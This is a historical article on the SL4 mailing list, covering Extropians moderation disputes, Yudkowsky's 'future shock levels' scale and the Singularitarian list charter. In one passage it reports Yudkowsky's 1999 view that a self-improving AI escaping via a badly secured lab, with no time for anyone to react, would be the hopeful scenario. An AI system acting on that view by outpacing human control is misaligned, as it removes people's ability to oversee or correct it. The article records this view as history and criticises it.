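# The SL4 mailing list: its founding, moderation and decline

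## Transhumanist mailing lists in the 1990s

SL4 ("Shock Level Four") was an email discussion list about superhuman artificial intelligence and other extreme future technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, opened it in February 2000 for people already comfortable with such ideas; *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February. The name refers to the top of a scale he published in 1999, which sorts people by how radical a technology they can contemplate calmly. SL4 was one of the first places where people continuously debated whether a machine smarter than humans would be safe. It had split off from the older Extropians list, and many of its habits are easier to understand as reactions to problems there. SL4 faded after discussion moved to the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

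### How a mailing list worked

A mailing list is a group whose members can email all the others through a program that distributes their messages. To join, a newcomer usually sent a single "subscribe" command to an address that the software read, and then received every member's posts in their ordinary inbox. Posts went to a second address. People confused the two often enough that Oberlin College's *Mailing List Etiquette* warned against sending "Unsubscribe me" to the whole membership. That mistake could draw an abusive reply, known as a "flame", and an exchange of flames was called a flame war.

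A thread consisted of a message and the chain of replies to it, which readers followed by subject line. Software settings shaped how threads grew. On the Extropians list, the program altered each message's header so that pressing "reply" sent the answer to everybody, as the list's manager, David McFadzean (1996), explained to new subscribers in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. A member who wanted to write to the author alone had to address the message by hand. In *Netiquette Guidelines*, Hambridge (1995) pointed out that even a system administrator could not retrieve a message once it was sent, and reminded readers that lists often kept archives that a future boss might read.

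Anyone could read the Extropians' archive on the web, and some members took it very seriously. In June 1999 Yudkowsky came to believe that nobody had saved the list's early years, and he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, writing largely in capital letters. Max More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax because More had kept practically all of the early messages.

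Mailing lists had no way to vote on messages or rank them. Messages arrived in the order they were sent, and a careful essay looked the same as a one-line insult. In *Re: Can we please dekookify the list?*, Atkins (1999) suggested adding two links to the foot of every post, one to click if the thread had wandered off topic and one to click if the author should leave the list, with software to count the clicks. Such features became ordinary on later websites, but in 1999 somebody on the list would have had to build them. Experienced members filtered messages in their own mail programs, but newcomers got a "raw feed", as Atkins (1999) complained in *Re: Improving the list*. Filtering out one sender also didn't remove other people's replies to him.

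If a pointless message takes ten seconds to open, recognise and delete, it would take up nearly two hours of readers' combined time on a list with 660 subscribers, the size of a late-1990s fiction list that The Dragon De Monsyne described in *looking for stats*. Someone who spent a few minutes a day sending five such messages would use up more than a working day of other people's time, every day.

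*Managing the Virtual Commons* (Kollock and Smith, 1994) described the general form of the problem. It compared Usenet, a large system of public discussion groups, to a common pasture on which each herder gains by adding one more cow. The scarce resources online were machine capacity and members' attention. Each poster could reason, with some justification, that his own messages made no noticeable difference, but if enough people reasoned that way, the group became useless. The problem was probably worse on mailing lists, because subscribers received every thread, while Usenet readers could choose threads from a menu.

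The standard advice was to ignore provocation and settle disputes by private mail. That works only if everyone follows it, because a single public reply restarts the thread. Clay Shirky observed in *Group as User* (2004) that almost every long description of mailing lists over about thirty years had mentioned flaming. He concluded that list software was, among other things, "a tool for creating and sustaining heated argument".

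When advice failed, the list's owner could remove a member. Living Internet's *Mailing List Use* treats this as a rare step that owners take to keep the list usable for everyone else. It was also a crude one, since owners had few options between a reprimand and expulsion.

Timothy May, a leading figure on the Cypherpunks list for cryptography enthusiasts, thought a dead list was a worse problem than a noisy one. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, May (1996) compared lists to bars, some crowded and some empty. He argued that lively lists were noisy, and that filtering a busy list was far easier than reviving a dead one, using the Extropians as a cautionary example.

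### The Extropians list

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The main transhumanist mailing list of the 1990s was run by the Extropians, a libertarian branch of the movement. Their name came from "extropy", which the list's welcome message defined as a measure of intelligence, information, vitality, opportunity and capacity for growth. Max More and a friend who went by T. O. Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The mailing list followed in 1991, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed*, though More remembered the date as "1991 or 1992".

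*A double feature on the Extropians* names several prominent members, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, who later started Overcoming Bias, and Wei Dai, whose website now carries a copy of the SL4 archive. The welcome message gave the list's interests as life extension (including cryonics, freezing the dead in hope of later revival), artificial intelligence, ways to raise human intelligence, nanotechnology, space colonisation and "individualist, voluntary approaches" to politics. Its reading list included David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for capitalism without a state, alongside books on nanotechnology and robots. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) introduced the group to readers of the British *Observer* as people who wanted to be immortal and to privatise the oceans and the air.

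*An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list*, a browsable edition of the list's archive, holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 a day. Traffic was slightly higher in the months before SL4 opened. Going by the archive's numbering, the list received 14,352 messages between Yudkowsky's announcements of 5 April 1999 and 1 January 2000, about 53 a day. The number of subscribers is unknown.

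Traffic had varied widely before that. By May's account, the Extropians had more daily mail than the Cypherpunks for most of 1993, and members complained of noise. The organisers tried ratings for posters and posts, then quotas on how much one person could write. May thought these measures did more harm than the noise. He and another heavy contributor, Perry Metzger, had left by early 1994. *Extropians List Statistics* (Wilson, 1994) relays figures for late May and early June of that year that show 24 messages in all, about three a day. May did not claim that the quotas had caused the decline, and he declined to go into the history, so the cause remains uncertain. Even so, anyone who later proposed new controls had to deal with the collapse as a precedent.

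In its early years the list had been private, open to members of More's Extropy Institute and other paying subscribers, most of whom knew each other. Around the middle of 1995 the list became free, and strangers joined. In *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, Greg Burch (1998), a lawyer and a director of the institute, gave this as the reason the list needed written rules again.

The Extropians argued constantly, but within limits. The 1996 welcome message described the list as a place for exchanging new information, "not as a forum for debating the basics". A member who defended socialised medicine, or a natural death at sixty, could expect others to refute him and then ignore him. The rules banned insults and public replies in defence of one's honour. The list had a self-described private legal code for disputes, with the administrator as judge and an adjudicator for appeals.

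Burch's 1998 version of the rules still resembled court procedure. A complainant had to identify the offending message and certify that he had first tried to settle the matter off the list, and the loser could appeal to a panel of institute members who held no office. Yet the same document described the whole procedure as a courtesy and reserved the institute's right to remove anyone at any time without notice, so the owner kept the final say even among people who distrusted authority on principle.

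In February 1999, subscribers quarrelled seriously over whether the list's owner should intervene more. Atkins offered the institute at least $10,000 a year for five years if it made progress on ridding the list of cranks, or "dekookifying" it. Harvey Newstrom (1999), in *Re: Can we please dekookify the list?*, urged the institute to secure the money and proposed that a team of volunteers work around the clock to divert off-topic posts to a second list. If people disliked human moderators, he suggested, a program could divert posts by keyword, starting with "guns", "CIA" and "UFO".

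Yudkowsky proposed a different scheme, in which newcomers would see any post that at least one of three leading members, More, Anders Sandberg and Lee Daniel Crocker, chose to receive. The three could also mark posts down to remove them from a filtered archive. Natasha Vita-More called this adolescent and objected to placing one person above another. Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Re: Improving the list* that somebody had to name names and that he was going to do it anyway.

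Crocker, one of the three, favoured "continued anarchy". Drawing an analogy with antibiotics, he argued that people shielded from bad ideas lose the ability to fight them, while the bad ideas that survive grow tougher. If there had to be controls, he wanted them to limit volume, so that unpopular members would never be silenced entirely. Atkins (1999) replied in *Re: Improving the list* that this made sense and that he would send his cheque the next day.

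Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In *Kookiness and immunity* (1999), he argued that children who grow up without kooks are better at spotting them, and that the list had far more kooks than was useful anyway. He added that his real objection was to stupidity, meaning a lack of original and interesting ideas, and that an intelligent kook who could spell was welcome. Rules about civility or topic would not exclude the posts he minded most, and judging originality requires someone whose judgment the others trust.

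By June 1999 More was close to giving up on the Extropians list as it stood. More (1999), in *Improving the Extropians list*, wrote that it held excellent content "buried under piles of low value verbiage" and that he did not much want to show it to intelligent, mature newcomers. He asked for ideas. Daniel Ust (1999), in *Re: Improving the Extropians list*, proposed limiting each subscriber to three posts a day of up to five kilobytes each, and was pleased that neither rule restricted anyone's opinions. A day later More (1999), in *META: New horizons for the Extropians list*, suggested closing the list while the institute reconsidered its purpose. An anything-goes list would replace it, and a set of focused lists would follow. He had little time to work on this because a biotechnology conference was taking up all the hours he had for the institute.

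The Extropians list was still active in October 1999. *Extropians by date* (1999), an index to its archive, shows 100 consecutive messages from around 22 October, roughly two days' mail. More than forty belonged to a thread called "religion bashing" or to its offshoots on topics such as reincarnation and faith in science. Eleven were about the novelist Ayn Rand and her philosophy. Thirteen dealt with artificial intelligence, nine of them under the subject line "Preventing AI Breakout". Subscribers were thus already discussing the topic that would occupy SL4, but a reader interested in it had to look through many messages on other subjects.

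### Yudkowsky in 1999

Two of those nine messages came from Yudkowsky, who had turned twenty the month before. He was self-taught and had been on the list since at least November 1996, when he wrote to a stranger whose remarks on nanotechnology in *Fortune* had started a discussion among the Extropians. Several members had talked about inviting the man to join, but none had done so. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) told him this was because the concept of "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to them.

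Yudkowsky's subject was the Singularity, the point at which someone creates minds smarter than human ones and the future becomes hard to predict. He got the idea from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described how writers who tried to extrapolate honestly had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because intelligences they could not imagine would create whatever lay beyond it. Yudkowsky admired Vinge for accepting a conclusion that spoiled the interstellar empires Vinge had wanted to write about, and wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that a good philosophy is one that contradicts you.

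By then Yudkowsky had written "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long design essay. He drew conclusions from it in a second work, which he announced to the list in *SITE: Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). In the second work he asked whether an AI as capable as a human would soon become far more capable, and what a superintelligence would want, and he responded to More, Hanson and Vinge by name.

Yudkowsky also wanted the Singularity to happen. He used "Singularitarian" to mean a person who works to bring it about, and in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) he gave the aim as reaching it "as fast as possible". When another Extropian warned in August 1999 of turmoil that humans might not survive, Yudkowsky disagreed in *Re: Singularity?* (1999). He wrote that with a worldwide computer network, some open-source code for a self-improving AI, and a nanotechnology laboratory with a badly secured internet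 connection, it would all be over before anyone had time to panic. He considered this the hopeful scenario. He worried instead about a slow and public transition, which he pictured as a madhouse in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000).

Yudkowsky (2000) published *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* on the web on 1 January 2000. The plan described how open-source AI development could start an AI industry and lead from there to the Singularity, with 2010 as the target date if work began soon. It also called for an institution to carry it out. In a note later added at the top, Yudkowsky wrote that the arrival of such an institution had made much of the document obsolete, including the idea of developing the AI as open source.

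That institution was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in July 2000 to build Friendly AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a superhuman AI designed so that its goals stay good for people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the features he thought such a design would need.

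## The 1999 scale of future shock levels

The scale behind SL4's name has five levels, numbered zero to four. Yudkowsky set it out in "Future Shock Levels", a short essay published online in 1999, but he had already described the levels to the Extropians on 9 November 1998 in *Re: Gingrich, Moynihan step down* (Yudkowsky, 1998).

The scale grew out of an argument about politics. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was stepping down, and a list member named Paul Hughes was delighted, because Gingrich had supported the death penalty for some drug users. Hughes added that reading or writing science fiction did not necessarily make anyone sane or decent. Yudkowsky thought it very nearly did. He would rather have the first 535 members of Worldcon, the annual science-fiction convention, in place of Congress than any other government in history. He wrote that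 reading science fiction made people smarter, less gullible and less likely to panic, and that the effect was stronger in Extropians and stronger still in Singularitarians. He then offered the scale as a way to picture this "hierarchy", so it ranked people from the start, with his own group, the Singularitarians, at the top.

A Paul Hughes, probably the same man, later gave a milder account of the scale's origin. Hughes (2011), in *How shocked will you be by the future?*, wrote that Yudkowsky had talked with futurists of all kinds and noticed that some ideas were too "far out" for some groups. Both accounts may be true.

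### What Yudkowsky took from Toffler

The phrase "future shock" comes from the American writer Alvin Toffler, who published the best-selling book *Future Shock* in 1970. It described a society in which possessions, homes and friendships were all becoming temporary, with sections on paper wedding gowns and "Rent-a-Person". According to Hughes, Toffler expected the change from an industrial to a "super-industrial" society to overwhelm people, and considered most social problems to be symptoms of this. Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, quotes him calling it a "real sickness" and "the disease of change". Bruce Wilson (2019), in *Back to the ‘Future Shock’*, lists confusion, anxiety, irritability and withdrawal into apathy as signs of being psychologically overwhelmed.

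Toffler used "future shock" to describe the effects of living through too much change in too little time. Yudkowsky applied the phrase to how people react when they hear about a possible technology. That reaction depends on the idea and on who hears it, so a speaker can estimate it in advance. Yudkowsky also placed Toffler's book at Level One on the scale.

### The five levels

SL0 describes people who are comfortable with the technology they already live with. In the 1998 message, Yudkowsky called SL1 the "baseline" and introduced SL0 only as the level below it. He placed Gingrich's general readership at SL0, along with a Congress "that keeps trying to censor the Internet". Rising (2008) defined SL0 as "the current norm" in *Society in Motion*, a set of notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

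SL1 is for technophiles, the sort of people who read *Wired* magazine. Its typical technology is virtual reality. Yudkowsky named *Future Shock*, Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead* and Gingrich's *To Renew America* as typical SL1 books.

He put the average science-fiction fan at SL2. Such a fan can contemplate medical immortality (medicine good enough that nobody has to die of old age), the exploration of other planets, and new cultures as foreign as those of aliens.

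SL3 was the average Extropian's level. It includes nanotechnology (building machines and materials at the scale of molecules), human-level AI, small increases in intelligence, the complete redesign of one's body, and uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of a person's mind.

SL4 was for the Singularitarians. At this level Yudkowsky listed the Singularity itself, the complete redesign of one's mind, "Powers" (a word from Vinge's fiction for beings far beyond human intelligence), and finally the evaporation of "Life as we know it". SL1 through SL3 consist mainly of things people might build or do, while SL4 is mainly about what happens once something smarter than people is making the decisions. This is why a mailing list about superhuman AI could use it as a name.

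Yudkowsky joked that if there was a Shock Level Five, he was "not sure" he wanted to know about it. That left others free to propose one, but an SL5 idea would have to disturb a person who was already calm about the end of ordinary life and the rewriting of his own mind. Most candidates are also things a superintelligence might do, which SL4 already covers. No agreed fifth level seems to have emerged, and Rising was still teaching the scale with SL4 at the top in 2008.

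The boundaries between levels were loose even for their author. In 1998 he put interplanetary exploration at SL2, and two years later he gave galactic exploration as an example of the same level.

### How to find a person's level

On Yudkowsky's scale, a person's level depends on what they accept calmly rather than what they know about. Al Gore had chaired Senate hearings on nanotechnology, an SL3 subject, but Yudkowsky suspected Gore was only "sucking up to the techies". Enthusiasm also disqualified people, and Yudkowsky said he had been too excited to be at SL4 himself when he wrote his earlier essay "Staring Into the Singularity".

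The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, publicised the scale on its website and asked readers which level they could face with "calm acceptance". They had probably chosen correctly if the levels below seemed boring and the ones above looked "flaky".

Few people used the scale this way. In October 2000 an Extropian, Alex Future Bokov, suggested that New Agers scored as high as Extropians and lacked only the discipline of critical thinking. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, replied that New Agers were around SL −3, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids". But he conceded that just about everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated people. He wrote that he generally let his audience decide such things, so he ought to revise the document "one of these days".

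Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the confusion. In *The Plan to Singularity*, published at the start of that year, he had directed readers who were "just in it for the future shock" to the sections they would enjoy most, including one on what to do if nanotechnology came first. Rising later described the SL2 person as a fan "obsessed with" futuristic technology, which does not suggest calm.

### One level at a time

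Yudkowsky also drew a practical rule from the scale, that nobody can be introduced to an idea more than one level above their own. If you go further, he warned, "They might believe you, but they will be frightened". A listener might accept the whole argument and still want no more to do with the subject or the speaker.

His example was a person still worried about virtual reality, whom he placed at the low end of SL1. One could try explaining medical immortality (low SL2) to her, but not nanotechnology (SL3) or uploading (high SL3).

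Telling someone who worries that people will lose themselves in simulated worlds that a computer might one day run her mind as software would make her fear worse, because she would have no body outside the simulation to come back to. Medical immortality is also strange, but it leaves her in her own body, in the ordinary world. Yudkowsky described only this first step, to medical immortality. A patient speaker might wait until she found long life unremarkable, then introduce molecular machines as the tools that do the repairs, and move from repairing brain cells to replacing them. By the time he reached uploading, she would already be used to most of what it involved.

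Yudkowsky also applied the scale to Gingrich. In his view, Gingrich wrote at SL1, probably toning down his ideas for an SL0 audience, and was very likely at SL2 himself, so he could have heard SL3 ideas "without screaming and running away".

The rule sounds plausible, but Yudkowsky offered no evidence for a limit of exactly one level, and the levels are too uneven to measure one. He also did not discuss how a gradual approach makes each step so small that the listener may never consider whether the final conclusion is plausible. This helps the speaker equally whether the conclusion is true or false.

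The Foresight Institute openly described the scale, or one very like it, as a means of persuasion. In its notice, it called the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering", meaning the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread. The institute said it was not endorsing any particular level as "correct", but in the next sentence it advised readers on how to move people up the scale, though not down, through careful wording. It also suggested that someone make the Level 4 ideas friendlier to newcomers.

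In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky applied similar thinking to the whole public. He planned to give programmers and internet tycoons the full case, and to give science-fiction fans and *Wired* readers a message that encouraged them to feel the Singularity was theirs. He also listed groups whose reactions worried him, including chief executives, Greenpeace, televangelists and truck drivers who had lost their jobs. He was willing to consider a milder tone for introductory pages and print, but saw no point in softening the advanced websites, because he thought opponents would accuse Singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity whatever they wrote.

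### Whether a higher level is more correct

Peter de Blanc criticized the scale in *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a post from his blog that he republished on LessWrong. He took a higher level to mean belief in more powerful technologies. He observed that people generally moved up the scale as they learned more, and that they considered the higher levels more correct. He agreed that the higher levels were more correct, and argued that this pattern revealed something irrational in how people think about the future.

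His reasoning starts from a rule of probability. If you expect to raise an estimate tomorrow, you already have a reason to raise it today. A rational person's estimates should therefore rise and fall with the evidence in ways that person cannot predict, so a predictable rise in shock levels is a sign of error.

De Blanc blamed the habit of imagining only the most likely future instead of imagining many and giving each a probability. He illustrated this with four technologies that might arrive within a century: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. An ignorant futurist gives each a 20% chance, while a knowledgeable one gives molecular manufacturing 70%, faster-than-light travel 8%, and the other two 1% each. Both sets of chances add up to 0.8, so the two futurists expect the same number of new technologies on average. When asked for a single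 forecast, each leaves out any technology with a chance below 50%. The ignorant futurist therefore predicts no change and gets the label SL0, while the knowledgeable one predicts molecular manufacturing and gets SL3.

One commenter worked out the full spread of possibilities. If the four technologies are independent of one another, the chances are as follows.

| Number of technologies that arrive | Ignorant futurist | Knowledgeable futurist |
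|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 27% |
| One | 41% | 66% |
| Two | 15% | 7% |
| Three | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Four | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

The ignorant futurist considers a wild future more likely, giving two or more of these technologies about an 18% chance, compared with 7% for the knowledgeable futurist, who is better at predicting which will arrive. De Blanc argued that the levels would disappear if people reported such spreads. He made an exception for SL4 because it concerns the consequences of one technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than the combination of many. His argument therefore has little bearing on the level that mattered most to the mailing list.

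Several commenters replied that de Blanc had the wrong definition. One compared shock levels to a fear of heights, arguing that someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can safely and rationally predict being less afraid by the end. Another, a former Singularitarian, was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, but said this did not mean believing it would happen. The commenters were right by Yudkowsky's original definition, but de Blanc was closer to how people actually used the scale, as Yudkowsky had admitted in 2000.

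The former Singularitarian also asked anyone who preferred de Blanc's definition, "Considered more correct by whom?" Alice, at SL4, thinks Bob becomes more correct with each level he moves up from SL0, while Bob thinks Alice becomes more correct with each level she moves down. People move in both directions, so the movement alone cannot settle who is right. Others in the discussion pointed out that Alice may know things Bob does not, in which case she can predict how he will change his mind, and his only fault is ignorance.

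After a month at the cliff's edge, a visitor stops fearing the drop, which is as dangerous as before. The visitor hasn't learned whether the rock will hold, and may have lost a useful reason to check. Likewise, calm about superhuman AI can come from long study or from mere repeated exposure. Gioia's objection to Toffler, that technology has numbed people rather than shocked them as Toffler expected, suggests that calm from repeated exposure is common.

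In *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay on imagining good futures, Yudkowsky argued that a future in which things had gone well would frighten people from the past. But he did not think shock was evidence of truth. He called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs, and noted that very few discomforts come from things getting better.

### Choosing members by shock level

A forum can use the scale to decide whom it is for, as SL4 did in its charter. This can keep technical discussions from starting over whenever a newcomer arrives, a problem the Extropians had tried to prevent by discouraging debate about the basics. If everyone who joins is already calm about the basics, members can discuss the details.

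Shock and doubt can look the same to an observer. By the Foresight Institute's test, a person is below SL4 if SL4 ideas look flaky to him. They may look flaky because they frighten him or because he has found a mistake in them. Members who assume he is frightened can explain his disagreement without answering it.

Yudkowsky tended to favor this kind of explanation. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he expected a substantial fraction of the public to react badly, either because the Singularity contradicted their deeply held moral principles or because they had "learned their reflex reactions from watching Star Trek". He did not mention people who might study the plan and conclude that it would fail or end in disaster. He also made the large assumption that his readers already knew "why a Singularity is desirable".

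People at SL4 did worry about the dangers of future technology. In a later exchange on the Extropians list, *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, Yudkowsky rejected the charge that belief in the Singularity led people to dismiss its dangers. He pointed to an archived debate about defences against runaway nanotechnology, in which he claimed to have had "the most worried outlook". *The Plan to Singularity* supports his claim, since he named nanotechnology there as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. But he treated that danger as a reason to build AI sooner, which made him less cautious about AI.

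How much doubt such a forum loses depends on how its members interpret the levels. Under the 1998 definition, the former Singularitarian on LessWrong would easily qualify for SL4 because he could discuss any scenario calmly, even though he believed few of them. If the level measures fascination, as most readers assumed by October 2000, he would probably not qualify and might not want to join.

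## From the Singularitarian list to the opening of SL4, 1999–2000

On 5 April 1999, ten months before he opened SL4, Yudkowsky announced a new mailing list to the Extropians, where Singularitarians could share advice and resources. It chose members by what they could contribute, whereas SL4 would choose them by what they could calmly contemplate. The address was sing@onelist.com. Yudkowsky shortened "singularitarian" to "sing" because the list's host, ONElist, put a list's name in the subject line of every message.

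He set the launch for Sunday 11 April. In the announcement's charter he wrote "Sunday, March 11th", almost certainly by mistake, since 11 March 1999 was a Thursday.

Extropians had already used ONElist for specialised lists. In September 1998, in a thread titled *Singularity mailing list*, one subscriber reported creating a list about the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it. Another recommended a list on practical ways to prepare for the Singularity and survive it. For his own list, Yudkowsky wanted to choose the readers as well as the subject.

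### Three complaints about the Extropians

In the charter, Yudkowsky called the Extropians list the parent of the new one. He wrote that the older list, at its height, was a group of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But people kept making the same three complaints about it: members did not talk enough about what to do now, nobody who was talking had the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor.

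The complaint about resources was a little unfair, since Atkins had offered to pay for improvements to the list two months earlier. But Yudkowsky's first priority was a list that could attract "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers, not just Singularitarians with a lot of spare time and no money. He wrote that a reader with only a slight interest in the Singularity should be able to put up with the list. In effect, he was designing it for the people most likely to leave, such as busy executives, who tolerate far less noise than devoted students.

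### Whom Yudkowsky would admit

Yudkowsky approved every member himself. Applicants registered on ONElist and then wrote to him. Anyone he did not already know had to send further information, such as their intended first post or a reason why he should be "begging" them to join. He asked people not to be insulted if he turned them down.

He admitted that the standards were not fair and explained them by supply and demand. People could contribute time, brains, influence or money. Singularitarians seemed to him to have plenty of brains and little money, so he would relax the requirement of dedication to let in any interested "random millionaire". Those with nothing scarce to offer would have to meet the strictest standards of intelligence, good manners and staying on topic. He hoped the enthusiasts would learn pragmatism from the tycoons and pass on some of their own dedication.

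He expected the first days to decide whether the list succeeded. In his "nightmare scenario", a crowd of "enthusiastic idiots" would post misspelt and wildly impractical proposals and argue with everything on ideological grounds until the serious members left.

Yudkowsky (1999) answered several Extropians' questions in *Singularitarians policy*, two days before the launch. Asked whether the list was only for the rich, he replied that volunteers, writers, students and researchers were welcome too, but that people whose time was valuable had to be able to read it. Another questioner thought the rule requiring correct spelling was unfair to non-native English speakers. Yudkowsky exempted them, explaining that good spelling saved readers some effort, but that he mainly wanted it as an easy test of competence, which did not work for people writing in a foreign language.

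He would let anyone working to bring about the Singularity join and lurk, reading without posting, for five years, but not someone who was merely curious. He thought each curious reader would make the others less willing to share valuable ideas, and would be nearly as likely to help after reading a summary as after reading the list itself. He was considering posting a weekly summary to the Extropians, without names or proprietary ideas, but whether he ever did is unconfirmed.

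This policy required him to tell a Singularitarian from a curious bystander. He conceded in the charter that running the list gave him no authority to decide who was a Singularitarian, "only the job of guessing". Yudkowsky still had no precise test nine months later, when he described in *The Singularitarian Principles* how he had tried to write a strict definition that would apply even to a Singularitarian AI. He had to hedge most of the principles so heavily that they stopped being interesting, and he kept only four as parts of a definition. He offered the rest as description, and added that nobody would lose their "status" for rejecting a principle.

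### What members could discuss

Most posts were to be announcements. Members could also ask and answer questions, but extended discussion was appropriate only for actual project and business proposals. Yudkowsky told members not to feel obliged to reply to messages, and especially not to argue. He did not want traffic for its own sake. He offered a "Golden Rule" for doubtful cases: a post could be boring or trivial, but never both.

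He excluded four subjects by name:

- whether a future is desirable in principle
- techniques for personal improvement
- philosophy, ethics and morality
- any question that does not reflect an immediate choice in achieving a reachable goal

He considered all of these questions legitimate but referred them to the Extropians list. He allowed some exceptions. A member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, or recommend popularising a moral principle. Members could also argue without the other limits about any Singularity topic too sensitive for public discussion.

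If a member proposed a project to write a self-improving AI, others could discuss at length who would fund it and which programmers to hire. Someone who thought the project was wrong could say so and cite a principle, but could not develop the argument. Nor could anyone start a thread on whether people should want a superhuman AI at all. The ban made sense if members had already settled that question, and Yudkowsky believed they had. But it also meant that the people most likely to try to build such an AI could not use the list to reconsider whether they should.

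The charter made every message semi-confidential unless its author marked it "public". Members were not to publish or quote semi-confidential messages, or discuss the ideas in them with friends. Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to describe a bright idea without giving it away entirely, or to mention their income or where they lived. He recommended encryption for real trade secrets. The Extropians' mailing list had once had a similar rule. In *Re: Nextropians*, Harvey Newstrom recalled that when only paying members could read that list, they were not allowed to copy its posts to anyone else.

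Yudkowsky described the list as unmoderated, meaning that nobody checked messages before they went out. But he would "summarily" remove anyone who leaked private messages, could not spell, reason or stay on topic, or harmed the list in some other way. Beginners who broke the rules would be gently referred to the Extropians. The list had no complaint procedure or appeal like those in Greg Burch's rules of the year before. Yudkowsky softened this by calling his idea of the list "only one opinion" and treating the topic rules as suggestions for members who had proved themselves.

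### What became of the Singularitarian list

The list was still in use on 1 January 2000, when *The Plan to Singularity* went out to its members, the Extropians and a third list called "transhuman", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the plan, Yudkowsky suggested that readers who wanted to help bring about the Singularity consider joining the Singularitarian list.

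That suggestion was still in the text after he last modified it in April 2001, more than a year after SL4 opened. This is weak evidence that the older list still existed then, because he had already marked much of the document as obsolete without rewriting it. Neither the date the list ended nor any decision to replace it with SL4 is confirmed, and it is unclear whether a tycoon ever joined. The confidentiality rule may partly explain why so little is known about the list, since members who followed it would have left few public traces.

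### The opening of SL4

The archive's first SL4 message is dated 6 February 2000, as the *Timeline of the rationality community* notes, but its contents are unconfirmed. Members were exchanging messages by March 2000, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, invited the Extropians to the first organised chat in February 2002. LessWrong's history of its own origins dates the creation of both the list and its chat room to "around 2001", which is too late for the list and too early for organised chats. This later account may have merged the two dates.

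The numbers on archived messages do not help with dating either. A message from 2 April 2000 is numbered 21261, which suggests that someone added mail from the earliest months to the archive later.

A person who was on both lists later remembered SL4 as splitting directly from the Extropians. By this account, Yudkowsky argued that most people could not think coherently about technology too many shock levels above what they knew, and then started a list for people who could. The account omits the Singularitarian list, and "split" overstates the break. Yudkowsky kept posting to the Extropians, and the Extropy Institute lent SL4 its server for that first chat. By about 2004 SL4 had its own website, hosted on the same machine as the institute's. There, SL4 told visitors that the two organisations were not affiliated but that many of the same people used both chat rooms.

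Like its predecessor, SL4 began on ONElist, at sl4@onelist.com. The service added advertisements to the foot of messages, including offers for a Visa card.

That exchange began on 12 March 2000, five weeks after the list opened, when a member named Patrick forwarded an article from that day's *Washington Post* about Bill Joy, the chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy was warning that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. He worried most about self-copying robots, nanotechnology and engineered organisms, because they would be very hard to recall once released. He thought them more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which are difficult to build, and expected the threat to come from individuals rather than states. When the reporter asked how he would stop this, Joy had no clear answer.

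Three weeks later Greg A, the chief executive of Fact Technologies, replied in *Re: washington post article* (2000) that he did have an answer, which was to use technology of the kind his company was developing. He said it would extend human control of the universe through waves of automation, while people restrained the growth enough to keep their "essential humanity". He recommended an automated telephone secretary as a working example of the social automation he had in mind.

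The Singularitarian charter allowed members to share news, so Patrick could have forwarded the article. Greg A could perhaps have made his sales pitch as a business proposal. But they could not then have discussed whether Joy was right that the world would be better off without some of these technologies.

### How SL4's charter differed

The exact wording of SL4's original charter is unconfirmed. The list had its own page on a website called Sysopmind by September 2000. What Yudkowsky and other members wrote elsewhere shows how SL4 differed from its predecessor.

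SL4 was easier to approach. Yudkowsky invited people on other lists over, giving them the page's address, and welcomed any Extropian who wanted to meet SL4's members to the first chat. Whether he also approved each subscription in 2000 is unconfirmed, but there is no sign that he still gave preference to the rich. Newcomers to the subject could expect less of a welcome. The website warned that whoever answered a beginner's question in the chat room might think the Singularity was a kind of fish, though it described the room as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the mailing list.

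SL4 also dropped the old secrecy, which Yudkowsky had thought people with proprietary ideas needed for protection. By April 2001 its archive was on the web, and Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, directed an Extropian to it for recent discussions. Anyone curious could now read the messages instead of waiting for a weekly summary.

The discussions Arctic Fox recommended were about creating an open-source AI that could improve itself, how the public would react to the Singularity, and how the Singularity Institute should handle the media. All three would have suited the Singularitarian list, so SL4 had not given up practical matters. It added the arguments Yudkowsky had previously sent back to the Extropians.

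In one such argument, in September 2000, Alex Future Bokov asked whether an "Earthweb" could do the work Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to do. The name came from a novel by Marc Stiegler, and Bokov used it for a worldwide network of discussion and trade that develops into an entity in its own right. He suggested that it might protect the world from a nanotechnological disaster with very little new technology, and that its priorities would be less likely to conflict with humanity's.

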